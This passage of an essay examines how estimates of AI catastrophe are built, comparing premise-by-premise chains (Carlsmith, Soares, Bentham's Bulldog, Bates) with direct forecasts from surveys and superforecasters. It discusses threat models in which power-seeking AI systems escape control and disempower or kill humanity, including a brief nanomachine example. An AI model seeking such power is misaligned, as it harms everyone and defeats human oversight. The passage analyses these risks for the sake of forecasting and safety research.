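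A large replication found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman used 603 Americans to repeat four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. One method was to change the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. In one of the original studies, the median estimate of a job candidate's chance of success was 40% with wording that suggested two possibilities and 23% with wording that suggested more.

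Ding and Feldman judged the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent support for the effect on one of the three questions in the first study, or in a study where people chose between rewards instead of estimating probabilities. The choice of categories therefore seems to influence estimates, but these experiments don't justify correcting an estimate of AI risk by a fixed amount.

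A yes-or-no question about AI catastrophe presents two outcomes, which would tend to pull answers toward 50% and so raise the estimates of people who think the risk is much lower. People with firm views should be less affected. AI researchers know a good deal about AI, but that knowledge may reduce the effect less on a question about human extinction than on one about next year's models.

### Long lists of routes to catastrophe

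Disjunctive arguments for AI catastrophe can overestimate its probability through an error that mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy. People who are reluctant to give a premise a probability of 99% may be equally reluctant to give a danger a probability of 1%, and small overestimates for many dangers add up to a large overestimate of the total risk.

The probability that at least one of n routes leads to catastrophe is:

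1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that a route leads to catastrophe, given that no earlier route has. In the table below, the true probability for each route is 2%, but the judge estimates 7%.

| Number of routes | True total | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 52% |
| 20 | 33% | 77% |

The judge's estimate for each route is only five percentage points too high, but with ten routes her total is almost three times what it should be. She could also raise the total by splitting one danger into two and giving each part the full 7%, or by listing the same danger under two names.

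Ignoring common causes has the same effect. Suppose the judge is right that each route has a 7% chance when considered alone, but only because she is unsure how competently people will handle AI. She thinks there is an 80% chance that they will be competent, in which case each route has a 1% chance. If they are incompetent, each has a 31% chance. With ten routes, the total is:

0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.69¹⁰) = 27%

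That is about half the 52% she would get by treating the routes as independent. With 20 routes, the correct total rises only to 35%, compared with 77% if she ignores the common cause. Each danger that does not cause a catastrophe is evidence that people are competent, so she should lower her estimates for the remaining dangers.

A long list of dangers can still be correct. Soares objected that Carlsmith's chain made the risk look too small. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%, not counting deliberate misuse. He thinks survival requires an unlikely series of events, but says people often assume he thinks this about catastrophe.

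His conditions for survival fall into three groups:

- The world has to allow a good outcome. For example, there must be some way to use early AI to prevent a catastrophe, a leading organisation must adopt it, and competitors and governments must leave that organisation enough time to carry it out.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have the most capable systems to study.
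- The organisation that builds the AI has to function well. Its staff must recognise warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and avoid leaking the technology.

If survival requires all of these conditions, failing to meet any one is enough for catastrophe, so the risk is disjunctive. Soares expects critics to object that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse by multiplying low probabilities of success. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. He also accepts that adding conditions cannot lower the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

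He is pessimistic because he thinks competence is low. He cites the American response to COVID-19, including what he describes as a federal ban on private testing, and doubts that a serious AI accident would make governments act more sensibly. His figure of more than 90% therefore depends heavily on this one judgment. Suppose a competent humanity would have an 80% chance of survival and an incompetent one none. The total chance of survival is then below 10% only if the chance of competence is below 12.5%. Someone who thinks governments and companies have a 40% chance of acting competently would get a 32% chance of survival, however many conditions were on the list.

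Soares, who calls his list a toy model, also says that some conditions can make up for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make careful coordination unnecessary. Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions would therefore make survival look less likely than it is.

The commenter titotal points out that the list also assumes that an early AI system that escapes control will defeat humanity. If such a system had a 60% chance of doing so, a 95% chance of failing to control AI would imply only a 57% chance of catastrophe from the first such system. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replies that human scientific ability is an accidental product of evolution, and that engineers should be able to build something far better. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players of the board game Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He adds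 that this does not prove AI would do as well in sciences that depend on physical data.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, makes this part of the argument disjunctive too. It argues that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. But these advantages may share causes, just as the dangers do. Outperforming scientists is also not the same as defeating humanity, so a person could accept every item on the list and still give that last step a probability well below 100%.

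### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can also change a direct estimate enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample examples of events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

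| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate of extinction from AI is 600,000 times as large when given as a percentage as when given as odds. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "2%" because it is near the bottom of the percentages people normally use. Asked for odds, the same person may think of lotteries and lightning and write "one in" some number of millions.

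FRI changed the examples as well as the format, so the format may not account for the whole difference. One example was a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, which may have led people to think the answer should be very small. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same examples and ask half for percentages and half for odds. It could also include more everyday examples, such as a one-in-six chance of rolling a five.

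Neither median is a reliable guide to what the public believes about extinction. People who had already thought about the question would probably be more consistent, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities, but their answers might still change. Even a fall from 2% to 1 in 5,000, far smaller than the public's, would reduce the estimate by a factor of 100.

The ratio between the two risks changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. The format seems to have changed the size of people's estimates but had little effect on how much of the risk they attributed to AI, although a ratio of two medians measures that share only roughly.

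Splitting the claim into premises avoids some of this problem, because people can state a probability of 60% easily in either format. But a short chain of moderate probabilities can't produce a very low total. Six premises would have to average about 5.7% each to give 1 in 30 million. If the true risk is tiny, such a chain will overestimate it, just as a direct answer in percentages may.

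## What do the premise-by-premise estimates of AI catastrophe say?

Carlsmith's April 2021 report estimates the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe, in which, by 2070, people lose control of AI systems that seek power and those systems permanently disempower humanity. He gives each of his six premises a probability of at least 40%, but their product is only about 5%.

The premises are about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people.

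The table gives his 2021 figures. Each probability assumes that every premise above it is true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an acceptable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
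| Damage: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He does not defend this forecast in the report, and he invites readers to use their own. A reader who is certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 would use 100% instead, which raises the product to 7.9%.

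He gives the incentives premise a probability of 80% because many useful tasks seem to need planning and strategic awareness. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead.

He found the premise about difficulty harder to judge. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways. But a system only has to avoid doing so in the situations it actually encounters, and people could limit those situations and the system's abilities. The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy, and he expects testing to expose many of them.

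Carlsmith thinks a trillion-dollar failure becomes much more likely if incentives are strong and safe systems are much harder to build, because people are then probably building dangerous systems that they badly want to use. He stops at 65% partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power. He says he has not thought much about the last premise.

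Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". The premises are too vague for a prediction market to settle. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He talks about AI risk mostly with people who worry about it, and he expects this has influenced him in ways that are hard to correct. He also discusses the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy, but points out that a direct forecast can hide how many things have to go wrong.

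He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, so he calls the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But the product is a lower bound only if his figures are right. If the true chance of disempowerment given the earlier premises were 10% instead of 40%, the product would be 1.3%, and adding a point or two would still leave the total below 5%.

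### The shorter version and the later figure

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity severely enough to be an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

This version leaves out incentives, so it also covers futures in which they are weak. Carlsmith lowers the figure for difficulty from 40% to 35% because dangerous systems are less likely to look attractive when there is little reason to build them. Together the two figures imply a 15% chance of the difficulty premise when incentives are weak:

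0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version can't be less probable, but Carlsmith's estimates give it 4.6% and the longer version 5.1%. He would have to raise the 20% to at least 22.6% to remove the conflict. The gap is trivial compared with a range of 1% to 40%, but it remains even though he had tried to make his numbers agree.

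The appendix also restates both arguments to estimate the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, which comes out at about 95%. Carlsmith doubts that any of the restatements removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he left his 2021 figures for the premises unchanged. Alex Bates, who later built a model on those premises in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, could not find any published changes to them that would explain the higher estimate.

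Small changes to the six estimates could explain Carlsmith's newer figure. Their product reaches 10% if feasibility and damage each rise from 65% to 74%, incentives from 80% to 91%, and difficulty and disempowerment each from 40% to 46%. It also reaches 10% if difficulty alone rises to 78%. Or Carlsmith may have kept all six estimates and decided that other routes to catastrophe were more likely than he had thought. For readers, the newer figure is much like a direct estimate, because they can't tell whether he had come to expect powerful AI sooner or had lost confidence in making it safe.

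### Where Soares and Carlsmith disagree

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares got 77% from the three-premise version, about 17 times Carlsmith's product. The last column of the table shows how much each premise contributes to the difference.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
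| Dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The two estimates differ most on what would happen after people had deployed dangerous systems. Soares's view of when powerful AI will be feasible explains very little of the gap between the totals.

Soares thinks an AI system mainly needs to think very well to be able to wipe out humanity. His example is a system that designs microscopic machines, which spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill them all at once. He expects abilities like this to arrive suddenly, because understanding 90% of a design does not give the system 90% of the power.

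Carlsmith replies that nearly working technology is often useful. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He suspects Soares is picturing a single system that could defeat everyone soon after it arrived, although other people would be improving their own AI and trying to defend themselves. He asks how Soares's numbers would change if progress were slower or such weapons were harder to build. Splitting the claim has led them to a narrower question, but they still need evidence about technology to answer it.

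The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable because Soares used his own idea of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition, so some of the difference may come from the definitions. The date also matters, because most of Soares's 23% is for the chance that people have more time than he expects. He would give much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

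The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes the estimate in a long reply. The Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents (10%).
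- Ordinary training makes such systems safe enough (70%).
- More sophisticated methods make them safe (70%).
- Near-misses lead people to shut the systems down (60%).
- The systems are unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

A catastrophe happens only if all five fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The Bulldog's 2.6% estimate is about half of Carlsmith's figure, although it has no deadline. He told Harms that the first item covers any time up to the very distant future. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI, to which he gives a separate 8%.

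The Bulldog knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it. He says he explicitly assumes at each stage that the earlier safeguards have failed, and still finds it far from certain that everyone would die. He contrasts this with Silver's forecast about Trump, arguing that if Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely have passed the rest.

Harms thinks the Bulldog makes all three of the errors that Yudkowsky described, the first of which is updating too little. The Bulldog trusts more sophisticated methods partly because they include shaping an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and training it in many different environments. But he had already relied on this kind of training at the previous stage, and the new stage assumes that it failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages, which would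 give alignment a 91% chance of success. That figure is easier to question, because someone who would estimate 70% for each stage might never estimate 91% for the two combined.

This charge has the most evidence behind it, because anyone can compare the reasons given at the two stages. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the Bulldog expected, and other methods are more likely to fail too. If that lowered his second 70%, the chance that those other methods succeed, to 40%, his total would double to 5.2%.

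A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the same reply posted on another forum, objected that Harms had read the earlier stage too narrowly. The Bulldog had written "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training), and the commenter took this as shorthand for all current methods. Harms agreed that he might have missed this and that much of his case against the first 70% was therefore too narrow. But the wider reading makes the overlap worse, because more of the methods the Bulldog counts as sophisticated would then belong to the stage that has already failed.

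Harms objects that the 2.6% estimate omits misuse, a gradual loss of human influence, dangers nobody has thought of, and a single rogue system in a world where nearly all the others are safe. Leaving out misuse is not an error, because the Bulldog counts it elsewhere. The rogue system is a better objection, because in Harms's paraphrase, which the Bulldog accepted, the second stage succeeds if the large majority of systems are safe. The two alignment stages together account for 82% of all futures, so if 3% of those futures still ended in catastrophe, the total would nearly double.

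The charge about middling probabilities is weaker. If the Bulldog had given 50% to each of the three stages about alignment and near-misses, his total would have been 9%. His total is lower because he is optimistic about those stages, and a reluctance to move away from 50% would have raised it. He may still be too optimistic about AI.

Harms also objects to the Bulldog taking an "outside view" of each step, which roughly means judging it on general grounds instead of its details. Someone could just as easily say that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

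In the reply, Harms also splits one of the Bulldog's safeguards into steps. For near-misses to save humanity, Harms says, an AI system has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the safeguard works 33% of the time, compared with the Bulldog's 60%, and the total risk rises to 4.4%. A commenter answered that doom requires several things all to happen, so survival requires only that one of them not happen. That is true of the five stages as a whole, but one of the ways to survive can itself require several things to go right.

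Harms says the Bulldog has readily acknowledged some mistakes and updated the review. Correcting for the overlap and for rogue systems might double or triple the 2.6%, but the result would still be far below Soares's 77%. Most of that gap exists because the Bulldog and Soares disagree about how likely it is that people can make powerful AI safe.

### Uncertainty about the premises

Carlsmith and the Bulldog multiplied one probability for each premise, although both were unsure of their figures. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wanted to see how including that uncertainty would change the result. He entered his essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, which asked about the risk once artificial general intelligence exists. He therefore adapted Carlsmith's premises by leaving out feasibility and the 2070 deadline. He also added a premise to exclude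 cases where people deliberately give AI a catastrophic task.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability for each of the six premises. The product of the average answers is 18.7%. He then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. For each premise, he picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together, and he repeated this 5,000 times.

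About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the products was 1.6%, which Bates calls the best estimate of the risk. He concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The survey answers had not changed, so the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes entirely from how Bates combined and summarised them. A smaller example shows how. Suppose there are two premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely products:

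| First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four products is 25%, which equals the product of the two averages (50% × 50%), as it always does for independent quantities. But the median is only 9%, and three of the four products are well below the mean. A high probability for one premise can't make up for a low probability for another, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

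The gap between the mean and the median grows with the number of premises. With six premises of this kind, the mean is 1.6%, but the median is 0.07%, about 21 times smaller. To test whether the number of premises explained his result, Bates merged some of them, leaving four. The geometric mean hardly changed, although extremely low products became rarer. When he varied Carlsmith's original figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's. Bates's low figure therefore depends mainly on how widely people's answers differ.

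The geometric mean also depends on how Bates treated extreme answers. He changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% so he could convert the answers to odds, and he assumed people who gave such answers meant "almost certain". If he had changed 0% to 0.1% instead, the geometric mean would have been lower, while the ordinary mean would hardly have changed.

(Bates puts the ordinary mean of his simulations at "perhaps around 15%". Independent draws from the survey answers should average close to 18.7%, so either his figure is only rough or the model differs slightly from his description.)

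### Correlated premises

For any two uncertain probabilities X and Y:

mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and low together, and zero if they are independent. In the example with two premises, suppose the probabilities are either both 10% or both 90%. The product is then either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. With six premises that are either all 10% or all 90%, the mean rises from 1.6% to 27%.

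A judge who updates on the first premise, as the chain rule requires, gets the same 41%. If that premise turns out true, there is a 90% chance that this is a world of high probabilities, so the chance of the second premise is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

Multiplying 50% by 82% gives 41%, so her answer already includes the correlation.

Bates's method removes any such correlation. He admits that it is "incredibly brittle" when the premises are correlated. His example is that people might first build powerful AI by copying a human brain, which could also make it easier to give the AI human values. He tried to adapt the method to allow for correlation, but decided that doing so needed a better statistician.

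Respondents' answers are probably correlated, since a person who is pessimistic about one premise may be pessimistic about the next. The model draws each answer separately, so most of the combinations it produces are ones that no respondent believes. Bates could instead have multiplied each person's answers together and then averaged the 42 products. If pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every premise, that average would be higher than 18.7%.

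### Which figure to act on

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 40% chance that it is 45%. The probability of catastrophe is then:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 45% = 18.6%

The mean is 18.6%, but the median is 1%, because we more likely than not live in the safer world. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard costing 5 units would certainly prevent it. Someone who acts on the median would calculate an expected loss of 1 unit and refuse to buy the safeguard. The actual expected loss is 18.6 units, so the safeguard is well worth buying.

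Bates's claim that the risk is probably below 3% can therefore be true even if the probability to use in a decision is much higher. He partly accepts this, saying that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds and that he does not want to emphasize the figure too much. He also thinks that most efforts to reduce the risk that were worthwhile before his analysis would still be worthwhile after it.

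A commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds could in any sense be someone's probability. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, although there are exceptions and others had objected to it. But averaging over worlds that might be the real one is a different task, and the rules of probability require the ordinary mean for it. Even for combining forecasts, the geometric mean would apply to the 42 people's own estimates of the risk, not to 5,000 mixtures of their answers.

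Carlsmith's doubts about his figures are not in themselves a reason to lower his 5%. If each figure is the probability he would bet on after assuming the earlier premises, it already reflects his uncertainty about that premise. The 5% is too low if he didn't fully adjust the later figures to the assumption that the earlier premises are true, and too high if he overestimated the probability of some premises.

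The spread of possible risks still matters because it affects the value of learning more. In the safeguard example, buying the safeguard in every case gives an expected net benefit of 13.6 units. Someone who first found out which world was real would buy it only in the dangerous one, for an expected net benefit of 0.4 × (45 − 5), or 16 units. The information is therefore worth up to 2.4 units. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and thinks the most useful single question may be whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower them.

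## Do premise-by-premise estimates differ from direct ones?

The probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises multiply to about 5%, and the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% without judging any premises. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey question had no deadline, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. A fairer test of the two methods would have the same person estimate the probability of the same event both ways.

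### Reviewers who gave both figures

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, several of them philosophers or AI-risk researchers, gave an overall probability as well as probabilities for his premises. They filled in a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which describes the report as assigning rough probabilities to the premises "(and ultimately, the conclusion)". The instructions in Aschenbrenner's completed copy (2021) asked only for a "loose sense" of how likely each claim seemed, and did not ask for an overall probability before the reviewer had judged the premises.

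Nine of the 12 gave a figure for every premise. The table compares the product of those figures with the total each reviewer stated.

| Reviewer | Product of the six premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
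| Anonymous | 2.3% | 2% |

Seven of the nine totals equal the rounded product, and Levinstein's is only slightly higher. These reviewers probably multiplied their premise probabilities and reported the result. Thorstad's total is one in five million, which few people would reach by intuition. Some reviewers may have started from an overall view and adjusted the premises until they multiplied to it. Either way, the total and the product are not independent, so their match doesn't show that a separate direct estimate would have agreed.

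The remaining three reviewers fit the same pattern. Soares's three probabilities multiply to 77%, and he put the total above that. Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, but his probabilities for the first five multiply to 1.7% and his total is 2%. Another anonymous reviewer gave mostly upper and lower limits, which are compatible with the reviewer's stated total of less than 0.001%.

Kokotajlo's total probability of catastrophe is about one and a half times the product of his probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Both figures could be right, because the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. But AI would then have to cause a catastrophe in about 38% of the futures in which at least one premise fails. Those include the futures in which nobody can build the systems by 2070, which he gave a probability of 23%. If none of these ended in catastrophe, AI would have to cause one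 in 64% of the remaining futures in which a premise fails.

He may instead have thought the product was too low, since his objections to the report included worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. To reach 65%, he would have had to average about 97% on the five premises after feasibility, but he averaged 89%. Someone reluctant to write 97% five times in a row would end up with this sort of gap.

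In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complained that Carlsmith's way of splitting the risk may push people towards estimates that are too low, yet the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to the 30% he stated. He gave every premise except feasibility at least 75%, so he may have corrected for the problem. He also gave 35–40% for an existential catastrophe brought about by AI in any way, which is higher because it covers a broader event, not because he used a different method.

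A match between the two estimates also doesn't rule out mistakes in the premises. Aschenbrenner's 0.5% depends on a 20% chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into permanent disempowerment. He chose 20% partly because he finds it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in a correlated way. Carlsmith replied that they would have a common cause of failure if nobody had worked out how to build safe ones. An earlier premise already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build, so Aschenbrenner may have updated too little on it. If he had doubled the 20%, his product would have doubled, and his total would presumably have doubled with it.

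### Good Judgment's superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to judge Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract for the project. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

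| Premise | Median, working alone | Final median |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of these medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median of the stated totals** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The final medians are higher than Carlsmith's own figures for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Carlsmith gives less weight to the 40% median for the last premise because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, which forecasting skill may not help answer.

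Carlsmith also pointed out that the final medians for the premises multiply to only 0.2%, although the median forecast for the whole was 1%. But when the forecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to three times their median total, so the final gap may not mean that splitting the question lowered the estimate by a factor of five.

The product of the median premise estimates can be higher or lower than the median total, even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose Ann gives two premises 20% and 80%, Ben gives them 50% and 50%, and Cara gives them 80% and 20%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives totals of 16%, 25% and 16%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each premise is 50%, and the product of those medians is 25%. If Dan, who gives both premises 20%, replaces Ben, the median total is still 16%, but the median for each premise falls to 20%, and the product of the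 medians falls to 4%.

Individual forecasters' answers are more informative. Of the 21 who worked alone, 17 gave one clear figure for each premise and for the overall probability. For 13 of those 17, the overall figure equals or nearly equals the product of the premise figures, which again suggests that they calculated it by multiplying.

In two of the four exceptions, the direct estimate is far higher than the product of the premises. One forecaster gave 7% for damage, 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% for the whole argument, but all six of this forecaster's premises multiply to 0.007%, about 700 times less than the stated total. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same three premises and 15% for the whole, but the product was 0.4%. Both may have estimated the overall probability of each later premise instead of its probability if the earlier ones came true. That would make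 their figures nearly consistent, and it would mean that multiplying their premises badly underestimates the risk they saw.

The gaps for the other two forecasters are modest. One forecaster's premise probabilities multiplied to 2.8%, and their direct estimate of the total risk was 5%. Other routes to catastrophe might explain the difference. The second forecaster's premise probabilities multiplied to 16%, but their direct estimate was 12%, which other routes can't explain because they can only add to the total.

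Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers and these 17 superforecasters, five people gave direct estimates that clearly differed from the product of their premise probabilities, and four of those five direct estimates were higher. Yudkowsky's criticism of multiplying stages and the possibility of unlisted routes to catastrophe are both reasons to expect higher direct estimates. But if each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five would be higher almost one time in five.

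Good Judgment also told the forecasters in its survey that a chain of premises might produce numbers that are too low, then asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. The published table of probabilities has no column for their answers. Even a complete set would be hard to interpret, because the question suggested which way the gap should go, and having already judged the premises may have made it hard for forecasters to remember what they would have said otherwise.

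Good Judgment also asked forecasters for something closer to a direct estimate, the probability that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because people had lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The final median was 6%. Forecasters also gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's whole argument.

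The later deadline could account for this difference. After its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants how likely human extinction was if AGI arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, the superforecasters' median was 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% for extinction by 2200. The starting conditions also differ. Good Judgment's forecasters gave Carlsmith's feasibility premise a probability of 80%, twice what they gave AGI by the same date, because a system can meet his definition by outperforming people at only some important tasks.

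### Groups that gave direct estimates

The tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in several risks. They judged AI risk without working through Carlsmith's premises. The table compares their answers with those from other groups.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment superforecasters, after judging premises | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 1% |
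| Tournament superforecasters | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |

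The closest comparison is between the two groups of superforecasters. Good Judgment's 1% falls between the tournament's figures for near-extinction and for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and its deadline is 30 years earlier. These figures give no sign that judging the premises lowered the total, but the outcomes are too different to compare precisely. Permanent disempowerment might leave most people alive, and a disaster might kill a billion people without ending civilisation.

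The tournament figures depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe was nearly six times their median for near-extinction, and the experts' was four times theirs. Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 raised the superforecasters' median for near-extinction about 13-fold, from 0.03% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 1.1% to 3%. For near-extinction by 2100, the experts' median was almost eight times the superforecasters'. If estimating premise by premise only doubled or halved the answer, the effect would be hard to notice among differences this large.

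Hadshar also compares Carlsmith's 14% chance that power-seeking AI causes over $1 trillion of damage with the tournament's figures for catastrophe, meaning the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A very bad cyberattack could do over $1 trillion of damage while killing few people, so Carlsmith's figure should be much higher than the tournament's, whichever method people use.

The tournament's follow-up survey allows a rough comparison of direct and split estimates from the same people. The 78 superforecasters who took part in it had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. They gave 1% on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. If one person held both median estimates, they could consistently give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because a higher figure would make extinction following AGI more probable than extinction from AI overall. Good Judgment's superforecasters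 gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Multiplying that by 1% gives 0.4%, nearly twice the direct estimate.

So in this case the premise-by-premise estimate may be higher than the direct one. But the figures for AGI's arrival and its danger come from different groups with different definitions of AGI. The follow-up question also did not say that AI had to cause the extinction, so some people may have included extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic.

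The groups were also paid differently. For forecasts beyond 2030, FRI rewarded people for accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, while Carlsmith's reviewers had no such reward. The people who were best at this tended to give lower estimates. The AI experts in the top fifth, of whom there were only five, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

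Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament groups' views changed little over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. One participant later wrote that barely any arguing took place in their subgroup, so this may be weaker evidence that the groups were stubborn. Results so far don't settle which group to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

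### A closer look at the disagreement

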